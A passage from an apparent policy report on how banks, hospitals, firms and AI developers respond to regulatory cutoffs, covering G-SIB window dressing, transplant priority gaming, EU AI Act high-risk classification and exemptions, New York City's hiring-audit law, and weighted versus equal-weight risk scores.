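GFMA, IIF and ISDA, trade bodies that represent banks and derivatives dealers, objected that they did not believe the proposal was based on robust evidence of window dressing. The industry has also argued that US data show no clear sign of it. Data from Naylor and colleagues contradict this for derivatives, which fell sharply at US banks at year-end after 2016. The argument is more plausible for repos, where the year-end falls were most striking in the euro area. Earlier US research is also less conclusive about the cause, because it compared G-SIBs with other banks, which differ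 from them in many ways besides the capital rule.

On 16 October, the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to address window dressing, together with a consultation on the method as a whole. The reporting threshold may also change. Banks must currently report if their exposures exceed €200 billion. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, found that raising the threshold to €350 billion could reduce the number of banks with additional reporting duties by 60%. US banks also follow a separate and usually stricter version of the score. The US Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its own framework for the extra capital at the start of December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

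### Intensive care and the liver waiting list

Hospitals respond to cutoffs on behalf of patients, so their motives are harder to judge than those of banks. A doctor who moves a patient up a waiting list may be gaming the rule, giving good care, or both.

Until 2002, adults in the United States with chronic liver disease could gain priority for a transplant by being in intensive care, on the reasoning that the sickest patients would be there. But hospitals decided who went into intensive care, so they could influence their own patients' priority. A reform that year removed this advantage and ranked these patients by a score based on three blood tests, which a hospital cannot change by moving a patient to another ward.

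In *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010), Jason Snyder used the reform to test whether doctors had used intensive care only for medical reasons. If they had, the change in priority should have made little difference to how often they used it. He compared areas with one transplant centre to areas with several, because centres that share a supply of livers can gain at each other's expense by exaggerating how ill their patients are. A centre with no local competitor gains little by exaggerating, since a liver that goes to one of its patients usually comes at the expense of another of its own patients.

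Snyder found that intensive-care use fell most in areas with several centres. This suggests that some patients had been in intensive care partly to improve their place on the list. The difference between areas is stronger evidence of this than a national fall would be, because a general improvement in liver treatment should have reduced intensive-care use everywhere. But areas with several centres tend to be large cities, and their hospitals may have changed in other ways at the same time.

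A fall in intensive-care use also does not show that the wrong patients had received livers. If all the centres in an area exaggerated to the same extent, the order of the list may have changed little, and the main harm would have been unnecessary days in intensive care. If only some exaggerated, patients at the more honest centres would have waited longer.

### Balloon pumps after the 2018 heart rules

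In October 2018 the United States replaced its three levels of urgency for adult heart transplants with six. The new rules gave much of their priority to patients on temporary support devices, such as the balloon pump, which doctors insert into the body's main artery to help a failing heart. Patients who meet the conditions for a balloon pump are in the second-highest level. Those who are stable with a long-term implanted pump, and can often live at home, are usually in the fourth.

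After the change, the share of transplant patients supported by a balloon pump until a heart became available rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. The size and timing of the increase suggest that some of it may be gaming, since the new reward gives doctors a reason to choose the pump for patients who could manage on drugs alone.

But the share of transplant recipients with balloon pumps could also have risen without any doctor changing a treatment, because more hearts go to these patients under the new rules. Suppose 7% of waiting patients have a balloon pump and, under the old rules, receive hearts at the same rate as everyone else. If a new rule makes their rate 4.4 times that of other patients, their share of transplants rises from 7% to about 25%, even though no more patients have pumps.

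Doctors also have legitimate medical reasons to use more balloon pumps, because the best treatment depends partly on how long a patient will wait for a transplant. If a balloon pump leads to a transplant within weeks and an implanted pump means a much longer wait, a careful doctor may choose the balloon pump because it gives the patient a better chance. That choice follows the rule's incentive without misrepresenting how ill the patient is, but it can still be unfair to an equally ill patient whose doctor chose a different treatment.

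To separate these explanations, researchers would need to look at everyone on the waiting list, including those who never received a heart, and compare patients from before the change with equally ill patients from after it. If balloon pumps became more common among patients with the same blood pressure and heart function, doctors had changed their decisions. Researchers would still have to find out whether the patients did better as a result.

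Snyder's liver transplant study is stronger evidence of gaming because the reform it examined removed a reward. The 2018 heart rules added a reward and also changed which patients received transplants, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects.

### French firms with 49 employees

The bank and transplant rules combine several kinds of information, but organisations also respond to cutoffs based on a single number. In France, a firm with 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties that did not apply to a firm with 49. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

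The escape model predicts this bunching, which is easier to see here than in the bank data because a firm knows its headcount and can stop at exactly 49. The figures alone do not show how firms got to 49. Some may have decided not to grow, while others may have used temporary workers, set up a second company or underreported their employees.

Even a firm that really stays small does not necessarily make anyone safer. Its employees work under the same conditions as before, without the committee that the firm would have needed if it had hired a fiftieth person. A real and permanent change can therefore still defeat the purpose of the rule.

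### Four ways to respond, and what they mean for AI

The cases suggest four kinds of response to a cutoff. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Response | What the organisation does | Example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Changes something briefly, around the moment of measurement | A bank cuts its derivatives in December and restores them in January | A firm counts its criteria during a small pilot, before it uses the system on a large scale |
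| Reclassification | Moves a case into a different category without changing its risk | A hospital moves a patient to intensive care to gain priority | A firm describes an automated decision as a recommendation |
| Splitting | Divides one activity into parts that each stay below the cutoff | An owner opens a second company instead of hiring a fiftieth employee | A developer sells scoring and data matching as two products |
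| Real change | Permanently alters the activity that the rule measures | A bank permanently gives up part of its derivatives business | A firm stops collecting health data |

The G-SIB rules may have led to some real change as well as window dressing. *G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics* (2024), a ten-year review of the rules by the Bank for International Settlements, found that the largest banks' role had shrunk in every category of systemic importance, according to BusinessLIVE's *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules* (2024). The Basel Committee wanted this decline, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the banks themselves shrank. The scores measure shares, and most of the underlying totals have grown since 2013, so a bank's score could fall because it grew more slowly than others. Year-end figures also exaggerate the decline if window dressing increased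 over the period.

Timing is probably the response that AI regulators are most likely to overlook. A DPIA has to come before the processing starts, so an organisation usually counts its criteria when the system is at its smallest and simplest. A recruitment firm that tests its software on 200 applicants can honestly say it is not operating on a large scale. A year later it may have 50,000 applicants and a new source of data. Under the GDPR, organisations should reconsider when the risk changes, but the firm itself has to notice that it has crossed the cutoff. Asking about the planned number of users would reveal more than averaging past use, which is a poor guide to a system that is about to grow.

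In the bank studies, the largest year-end cuts were at banks just below a cutoff, which had the most to gain from a small change. This suggests looking for gaming under a two-criterion rule among systems that meet exactly one criterion, especially if an earlier version met two.

Most AI developers have far less reason than banks to reorganise their business to avoid review, because a DPIA takes staff time, whereas a single point on the G-SIB score can require billions of euros of capital. But avoiding review may also be much easier for developers. They may only have to rewrite a paragraph, while a bank that cuts its derivatives gives up real trades and may annoy its customers. None of these studies measures how burdensome review is for AI developers or how hard it is to avoid.

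Gaming a DPIA count would also be harder to detect. Garcia and colleagues could rebuild the banks' scores because supervisors already held separate quarterly reports in a standard format, and Naylor and colleagues had five years of data from before the capital requirements applied. With a DPIA count, an authority usually has only the organisation's own description of its system, written after the organisation knew the criteria. Without an earlier version or an independent record, the authority can't tell whether a system that meets one criterion was designed that way or once met three.

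## How can an AI product be framed to stay below the trigger?

A developer can sometimes change how a rule classifies its product without changing the software, because many AI criteria depend on what someone says about the product. Criteria about purpose, product category and the role of a human are especially easy to influence this way.

Programs that compare texts can use almost identical code to rank job applicants, route insurance claims or find duplicate invoices. An inspector who saw only the code could not tell which task a customer had bought the program for, so a rule about ranking applicants has to rely partly on what the developer says the program is for.

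A product's category can depend on a few words of marketing. A wristband that estimates blood pressure looks like a medical device if its maker promises to detect hypertension, and like a fitness product if its maker promises better training.

Claims about human involvement are even harder to check. In the hypothetical hiring example, the forty-person firm does not meet the criterion on automated decisions if its recruiter actually makes the decisions. The firm could describe her role in the same words whether she overrules the software every day or hardly ever.

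Other criteria are harder to avoid through framing, because an inspector can check whether a database holds fingerprints or count the people whose data it contains.

### A list of uses, not a count

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, relies heavily on a system's stated purpose. It classifies systems as high-risk using a list with exemptions rather than a count of criteria. A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent assessment under EU product law. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in the Act's Annex III.

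Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within these areas it lists about 25 specific uses, and a product that fits any one of them meets the trigger. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

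The provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, decides whether the system is high-risk, whereas under the GDPR the duty to count criteria often falls on the customer. A high-risk system also requires more than a single assessment, since its provider must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs, which is a high cost of review in the escape model.

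### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system that has a listed use but does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, illustrate each condition.

| The system's task | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
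|---|---|---|
| Narrow and procedural | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Showing officials which completed benefit checks depart from earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
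| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

The exemptions can overlap. The European Commission says a procedural task that comes before an assessment may meet both the first and last conditions, so a provider could justify its claim to an exemption on either ground.

A provider whose system meets one of the conditions does not also have to show that the system is safe. The Commission wants providers to interpret the exemptions narrowly, but it accepts that an exempt system may still carry some risk. A harmless system that meets none of the conditions is still classified as high-risk. The exemptions can therefore produce both missed cases and false alarms.

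A system that profiles people cannot use any exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. In one of the Commission's examples, software checks whether a company's hiring decisions depart from its past practice. The software could qualify as detecting patterns, but it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Software that assesses the risk of goods at a border from their description, route and container number does not profile anyone.

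A developer can keep an AI system out of the high-risk category under Annex III by arguing that its intended purpose includes no listed use, or that at least one exemption condition applies and the system does not profile people. If neither is true, the system is high-risk. Under a trigger that counts criteria, the developer may have to remove several criteria to stay below the threshold.

### Why adding a human does not help

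The recruiter's role in the invented hiring example can affect the DPIA count but not the AI Act's classification. Under the Act, the software is high-risk whether the customer is the small firm or the national retailer, because its purpose is to rank applicants. The European Commission states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", since it doesn't change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight once a system is high-risk.

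A human's role can support an exemption only as evidence of what the system does. If a recruiter writes a job advert and software corrects the grammar, her role helps show that the software only improves finished work. But if the software scores applicants and she approves the scores, her approval doesn't make the scoring a preparatory task. The Commission says a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement.

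This is a sensible response to a known weakness of human review. As *Red Teaming AI Policy* notes, people tend to rely too much on advice from AI and often pass on its errors and biases. Lack of time can have the same effect. If software ranks 500 job applications and a recruiter stops after the first 50 because she has found enough good candidates, the ranking has determined which 450 nobody reads, even though she made every formal decision herself.

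One drawback of the rule is that it treats a recruiter who reads all 500 CVs the same as one who reads 50, so thorough human review does not spare a firm the classification. It helps only later, when the firm shows that it meets the oversight requirement.

### Disclaimers, narrow descriptions and split systems

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A provider might therefore try to stay off the list of high-risk uses by excluding those uses in its terms of service. The European Commission considers this insufficient if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning promotes a high-risk use.

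Suppose a company sells a general writing assistant. Its terms of service forbid use in recruitment, but its website quotes a personnel manager who uses the product to shortlist applicants. Under the draft guidelines, the product's intended purpose would include recruitment. If the company removed the quotation and stated in all its materials that the product is only for drafting letters, the product would probably fall outside the list, even if it could still rank CVs when asked.

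A vague description does not help a product stay below the trigger. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Providers of general products therefore have a reason to state clear limits.

The European Commission also addresses splitting, which some French firms have used in response to cutoffs. If several modules together influence an individual decision, the provider must classify them as one system. For example, one module might extract qualifications from CVs, another compare them with the job description and a third rank the applicants. The extraction module might be exempt as a procedural task on its own, but it cannot use that exemption as part of a ranking system. The same principle applies to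 AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose. A module can still be exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence individual cases.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary, summarises the Commission's approach as "function not form". Its example is software that makes a household gas boiler more efficient. The software has no stated safety purpose, but it can still be a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or release carbon monoxide.

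The phrase fits Annex III less well, because the provider's description still sets the purpose if it is clear and consistent. Some boundaries also depend on details that matter little to the people affected. According to the European Commission, software that infers emotions from how a person types uses biometric data, but software that infers them from the words typed does not. Software that follows someone through camera footage by a red scarf uses no biometric data, so it falls outside the entry on remote biometric identification. Tracking the scarf may be less intrusive than face recognition, because a camera operator could lose track of the person if the scarf came off, but while it stays on, both systems let the operator follow one individual through a crowd.

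Loans are another example. Assessing a private borrower's creditworthiness is a listed use, but assessing a company's is not. The Commission also treats assessing an owner who backs her company's loan as unlisted, because the company is the main beneficiary. The owner may face much the same questions about her finances as if she were borrowing privately.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reported that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have been published by the start of December.

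### Registration and the new dates

A provider that exempts its system must document the reasons before putting it on the market and register it in an EU database. The record describes the system's purpose, the listed use it falls under, the exemption claimed and why the system does not profile anyone. This is stricter than the DPIA rule, under which a firm that counts only one criterion can stop there without creating a public record. Authorities can ask for the provider's record and penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

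Registration does not cover every form of framing, because a provider that concludes its product has no listed use has no exemption to claim and so nothing to register. If registering seems risky, the provider has a reason to argue that the product is outside the list instead of claiming an exemption within it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, kept the duty to register but reduced what providers must enter. It removed, among other items, the short summary of the grounds for the exemption. The database will still show which exemption the provider claims, but a journalist or a rejected applicant will not be able to read there why the provider thinks it applies. The provider must still keep its full assessment for the authorities.

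The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards had come out by then.

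If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules take effect, they will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells its recruitment software on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches a day later must meet them. The European Parliament and Council intended this as a grace period, so using it is legal. But the company may then put off a major redesign, even one that would make the software safer, because the redesign would bring the system under the rules. Providers and public authorities must bring systems intended for public authorities into line by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

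### Avoidance by scope, exemption and category

*Red Teaming AI Policy* sorts possible responses to the AI Act by the part of the law that a firm relies on. It covers "avoision", which falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. To count as avoision, conduct must comply with the letter of the Act, run against its purpose and make economic sense for the firm.

| What the firm relies on | Its argument | Example | Possible obstacle |
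|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Act does not cover the product | The firm puts a person between the AI and the final decision and says the product has no autonomy | The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that produce recommendations |
| Exemption | The Act covers the product but exempts it | The firm treats work with a commercial aim as scientific research | The research exemption requires research to be the sole purpose |
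| Category | The product belongs in a category with lighter duties | The firm presents an education product as a general-purpose model | Under the draft guidelines, broad marketing can bring in high-risk uses |

As the last column shows, some of these arguments may be weaker than they looked in 2025, because the taxonomy came out before the Commission's draft, which answers several of them directly. The open-source exemption also does not cover high-risk systems. The category group also includes deliberate underperformance on tests that help determine a model's category.

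Nobody knows how common this is. *Red Teaming AI Policy* states that there is little documentation of such conduct under the AI Act, because the law is new and firms are still working out their response. It relies partly on precedents from other fields. Chrysler, for example, designed a small car in 2001 so that US environmental rules would treat it as a light truck, a category with less burdensome requirements. Such precedents show that firms respond to legal categories, but not how many AI developers will do so. The courts have not yet interpreted the Act, and they may reject some of the arguments when they do.

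### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence on a trigger that depends on a human's role comes from New York City. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or classifies job candidates. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the software's score 34% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 33% each. If the employer changes the weights to 32%, 34% and 34%, the law no longer applies, although few candidates would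 get a different result. An employer that has never written down its weights has even more freedom to describe the software as a minor factor.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) organised a search of 391 employers' websites for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers had posted no audit, but they had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software, some may have decided that a human played a large enough role for the law not to apply, and some may have ignored the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

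A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that the city could not tell them apart very well either. The city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years, but this is weak evidence about compliance because candidates may not know that an employer has used one.

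These findings show that a trigger can fail when the regulated organisation itself judges the human's role and does not record its answer. They do not show how much of the failure was due to framing, because employers that describe their software as a minor factor and employers that have never heard of the law both publish nothing.

According to *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed AI policies that apply only where AI is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. This test would exclude software that influences many decisions without controlling any of them.

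### Health software and the edge of medicine

Under American rules on health software, a product's category can depend on its maker's claims. Since 2016, US law has excluded from the definition of a medical device any software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The maker of a wellness product therefore avoids the review that a medical device might need.

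In July 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wristbands, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. The FDA considered the feature a medical device because blood pressure readings are closely tied to the diagnosis of hypertension. WHOOP, which had presented it as a wellness function, disagreed.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its wellness guidance to accept some non-invasive wearables that report blood pressure as wellness products, if their makers meet certain conditions and do not offer the readings for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's dispute with WHOOP is weak evidence of gaming, because WHOOP openly advertised what the feature did and the FDA later moved the boundary.

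Whether decision-support software counts as a medical device depends on a human's role. Software that advises doctors is not a medical device if it meets four conditions: it does not analyse medical images or signals, it works with medical information such as patient records, its recommendations are for health professionals, and it lets them review the basis for a recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on the software. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites an argument that developers can sometimes avoid device regulation by placing a medical professional at the end of the process.

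The software must meet all four conditions, while the AI Act requires only one of its four. This difference matters when conditions are open to interpretation. If a developer had a 30% chance of making a plausible case for each condition, independently of the others, it could make a case for at least one 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴) but for all four less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴). In practice, the gap would be smaller because one claim about a human reviewer may support several conditions. The two sets of conditions also cover different things, so the calculation does not show which law is stricter overall.

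The last condition also requires more than a doctor's presence. A doctor who sees only that a patient has an 82% risk of sepsis can accept or reject the number but cannot check the reasoning. She can check it if the software also shows the readings and the guideline behind the recommendation. In a busy emergency department she may not have time, so software can meet the condition even when no one checks its reasoning.

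Under the revised guidance on decision support, also from January 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the conditions. A single recommendation could make the software a device under the earlier guidance.

### Telling avoidance from doubt and from breach

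A product can go unregistered or unreviewed for several reasons, and a regulator should respond differently to each. For example, three providers of hiring software might all conclude, for different reasons, that their products are not high-risk.

One provider removes the overall score but keeps the order in which applicants appear, and calls this a "suggested reading order". If a court accepted that this change keeps the product below the trigger, it would be avoidance, because the provider would have complied with the wording while applicants faced the same risk. The regulator would then have to change the rule or its interpretation. Under the draft guidelines, the provider's argument would probably fail because the software still evaluates applicants.

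Another provider sells a tool that groups CVs by the qualifications that applicants list. The provider cannot tell whether this is procedural sorting or an evaluation of people, so it writes down its reasoning and asks the authority. Its uncertainty is honest, and clearer guidance would resolve it. The European Commission says that classifying people by simple characteristics is not necessarily profiling, depending on the purpose of the classification.

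The last provider knows its product ranks applicants and tells its customers so, but it tells the authority that the product only removes duplicates. This is plain non-compliance, so an inspection might help, but a better definition would not.

The best way to tell honest doubt from deliberate framing is to check records made before anyone asks. An inspector can compare the provider's assessment with its sales presentations, its contracts and the screens that customers see. A provider in honest doubt will usually describe the product the same way to everyone and change its classification when the authority explains the rule. A provider that is framing its product has reason to play down a function to regulators while promoting it to customers, because customers are paying for that function.

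Providers currently have plenty of room for honest doubt about which systems count as high-risk. The Commission was legally required to issue its guidelines by 2 February 2026, but had not published even a draft by then (datalawgy, 2026, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance company, expects most providers to go wrong on Article 6(3) (quoted in ITPro, *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*). His company sells help with such problems, and he is forecasting how providers will handle rules that do not yet apply. Still, it is plausible that many early misclassifications will be honest mistakes rather than deliberate avoidance. Some cautious providers will also treat exempt systems as high-risk.

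### When a narrow design lowers the risk

Developers can argue that the rules are often meant to encourage them to limit a product so that it falls outside a high-risk category. The exemptions are based on the idea that a system does less harm if it does not influence the substance of a decision. If a developer removes the ranking function from its recruitment software and leaves only a tool that detects duplicate applications, the software is much less likely to reject someone unfairly. It would be wrong to call this gaming, even though the developer also avoids the high-risk rules.

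The draft guidelines support this argument. According to Freshfields, the Commission treats software that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's instructions as performing a narrow procedural task, and tools that only organise attendance data may also be exempt. Both help with personnel work without evaluating anyone. If the law placed them in the same category as software that ranks applicants, developers would have less reason to offer the more limited product. *Red Teaming AI Policy* also concedes that loopholes can produce socially beneficial innovation.

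A clear statement of limits can also reduce risk without any change to the code, because customers learn what the developer has and has not tested. The EU AI Act encourages such statements. A customer that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, and the original developer must normally help with documentation and technical access. The developer is exempt from helping if it clearly specified that the system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

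That release can also reward a developer for not thinking about obvious uses. *Red Teaming AI Policy* warns that providers may have an incentive to be "unimaginative" about what customers will do, because a narrow purpose means less testing and shifts responsibility to the customer. A small employer that uses a drafting tool to rank applicants becomes responsible for a system it did not build and lacks the documents needed to assess.

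A regulator can test the developers' argument by asking what the customer can no longer do. Removing the ranking function stops the customer from ranking applicants with the product, but renaming it does not. A real restriction may still move the risk elsewhere, because an employer with 500 applications and no ranking tool may paste the CVs into a general chatbot. Whether applicants are safer therefore depends on what employers use instead.

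## Would a weighted score do better?

A plain count gives every criterion one point, although some are stronger signs of risk than others and some are easier for a developer to remove. For example, people with alcohol use disorder who met the same number of criteria faced different risks depending on which ones they met. A weighted score can give more points to the criteria that matter more. Probability theory gives the ideal weights, but a regulator can calculate them only with data on which systems turned out to be high-risk.

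### The ideal weights

Suppose a share p of high-risk systems and a share q of low-risk systems meet a criterion. A "yes" is then p/q times as common among high-risk systems as among low-risk ones, and a "no" is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as common. These two figures are the likelihood ratios of the answers.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of high risk after an answer equal the odds before it multiplied by the answer's likelihood ratio. If the criteria are independent within the high-risk group and within the low-risk group, a regulator can multiply the likelihood ratios of all the answers in turn. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

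log(odds after the answers) = log(odds before) + the sum of the log likelihood ratios

The ideal score is therefore a sum, as a count is, but each answer adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A criterion's weight is the difference between what a "yes" adds and what a "no" adds:

weight = log(p/q) − log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

A plain count is ideal only if this weight is the same for every criterion, which means that all of them are equally informative.

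The next example has 1,000 invented systems, 100 of them high-risk, and three criteria. The weights use logarithms to base 2.

| Criterion | High-risk systems that meet it | Low-risk systems that meet it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large scale | 60% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Sensitive data | 30% | 10% | 1.9 |
| Secret monitoring | 20% | 1% | 4.6 |

Multiplying the likelihood ratios gives the chance of high risk for each combination.

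| Criteria met | Count | Chance of high risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| Large scale | 1 | 8% |
| Sensitive data | 1 | 18% |
| Secret monitoring | 1 | 58% |
| Large scale, sensitive data | 2 | 24% |
| Large scale, secret monitoring | 2 | 67% |
| Sensitive data, secret monitoring | 2 | 84% |
| All three | 3 | 89% |

If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of high risk is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The regulator should then review every system except those that meet no criteria or only large scale. A weighted score can select exactly these systems. No count cutoff can, because a cutoff of two leaves out systems that meet only secret monitoring, most of which are high-risk, and a cutoff of one adds about 435 systems that meet only large scale, about 400 of which are false alarms.

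Weighting helps modestly here. Across all 1,000 systems, the total loss from errors is about 9% lower with the weighted score than with the better of the two counts, partly because few systems meet the most informative criterion.

These weights do not correct for redundancy. If the regulator adds an exact copy of a criterion, the formula gives the copy the same weight as the original, although the copy adds no information. Logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates all the weights together, can divide the points between overlapping criteria. It also needs outcome data, often a lot of it.

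### When equal weights predict better

Weights estimated from little data can predict worse than equal weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared equal weights with regression weights, which are fitted to past cases. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, with the regression weights tested on cases not used to fit them.

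| What the model predicted | Cases | Measures used | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by academic staff | 111 students | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression predicted better than equal weights only in the largest study. In a small sample, regression partly fits chance patterns that will not recur. Equal weights avoid this error because nobody estimates them from the data. Dawes draws on computer simulations, and on mathematical work by Einhorn and Hogarth from 1975, to suggest that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per measure before it does better. The psychiatric study had 78 cases per measure. The study of grades had nine, and the study of staff ratings had about 18 because it estimated the weights from half of the students.

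Equal weights also do well because moderate changes in weights often make little difference. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though their weights are reversed.

By this rule, a regulator with nine criteria would need 135 to 180 systems with known outcomes, and probably many more, because serious harm from AI products is likely to be rare. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable choice for a new AI rule if certain conditions hold.

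The designers must know how each criterion relates to risk, so that meeting one never indicates lower risk. The criteria should also not be negatively correlated, because differently weighted scores may then no longer be similar.

Dawes also divided each measure by its standard deviation before adding them, which put them on a common scale. A plain count doesn't do this. In the example above, about 3% of systems meet the secret monitoring criterion and 51% meet the large-scale one. On a common scale, a "yes" to secret monitoring would be worth about three times as many points as a "yes" to the large-scale criterion. The evidence for equal weights therefore does not fully support giving one point to each criterion, especially when some are rare.

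The measure of success also differs. Critics objected that a correlation doesn't account for some mistakes being worse than others. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best from a set of options, such as the best applicants for a fixed number of places, so a good ranking is what matters. A risk trigger is used to decide whether each system needs a review, with no fixed number of places to fill, and two scores that rank systems similarly can still lead to different mistakes near the cutoff.

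Equal weights can help people who disagree about values to reach a decision. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new bullet, and opponents feared that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what mattered, and ballistics experts rated bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. Nobody could agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three ratings equally and found a bullet that had more stopping power and was less likely to injure than the one in use. The city council accepted it. But Dawes reports that the two risk ratings were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights gave the risk of injury about twice the influence of stopping power, which the policymakers had not chosen.

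A regulator with some data could compromise between equal and estimated weights. A blog post that borrows Dawes's title, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, suggests starting every weight at one and adjusting it only slightly to fit the data, though its author had not tried this.

### What a sum assumes

Any sum of points, weighted or not, lets a low score on one criterion offset a high score on another. Decision analysts call this compensation. Suppose a rule scores severity and reach from 0 to 10 and requires review when the total is 12 or more. Software that controls dialysis for a few patients might score 10 for severity and 1 for reach, so it would not need review, while a shopping tool that scores 4 for severity and 8 for reach would.

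A weighted score lets wide reach make up for low severity. This can be reasonable, since minor harm to millions may deserve as much attention as serious harm to a few. But if a regulator believes that a threat to life always needs review, changing the weights is an awkward solution, because severity would need so many points that reach would hardly matter.

A weighted sum also assumes that a criterion matters equally whatever other criteria the system meets. The Working Party's example of patient records contradicts this. An individual physician probably needs no DPIA but a hospital does, so large scale matters more for sensitive data than for an online magazine's mailing list.

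### The Choquet integral

With the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s, the regulator gives a value to every combination of criteria. That value can be less or more than the sum of the values of its individual criteria. In this example, meeting all the criteria has a value of 1.

| Combination | Value |
|---|---|
| Any one of scoring, automated refusal and sensitive data | 0.4 |
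| Scoring and automated refusal | 0.5 |
| Scoring and sensitive data | 0.8 |
| Automated refusal and sensitive data | 0.8 |
| All three | 1.0 |

Automated refusal adds only 0.1 when a system already meets the scoring criterion, because the two criteria often record the same fact. Sensitive data adds 0.4. If the cutoff is 0.55, a system that meets both overlapping criteria needs no review, but one that combines either of them with sensitive data does.

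With yes-or-no answers, the regulator simply looks up the value of the combination. The integral is needed when the answers are matters of degree. Suppose a system rates 0.8 for scoring, 0.6 for automated refusal and 0.2 for sensitive data. The calculation goes up from the lowest rating:

- all three criteria reach 0.2, which adds 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20;
- scoring and automated refusal rise together from 0.2 to 0.6, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20;
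- scoring alone rises from 0.6 to 0.8, which adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

The weighted total is 0.48. If the system instead rated 0.2 for automated refusal and 0.6 for sensitive data, its ratings would have the same sum, but its weighted total would be 0.60 and it would need a review.

Counting by families, which gives overlapping criteria one point between them, is a simple version of the same idea. The Choquet integral can also partly discount overlapping criteria, or give a bonus to a pair such as sensitive data and large scale. But with nine criteria, it requires choosing a value for each of the 510 combinations between none and all. A simpler version that adjusts only for pairs still needs nine weights and 36 adjustments, and a firm would find it hard to check the result by hand.

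### The Alkire-Foster method

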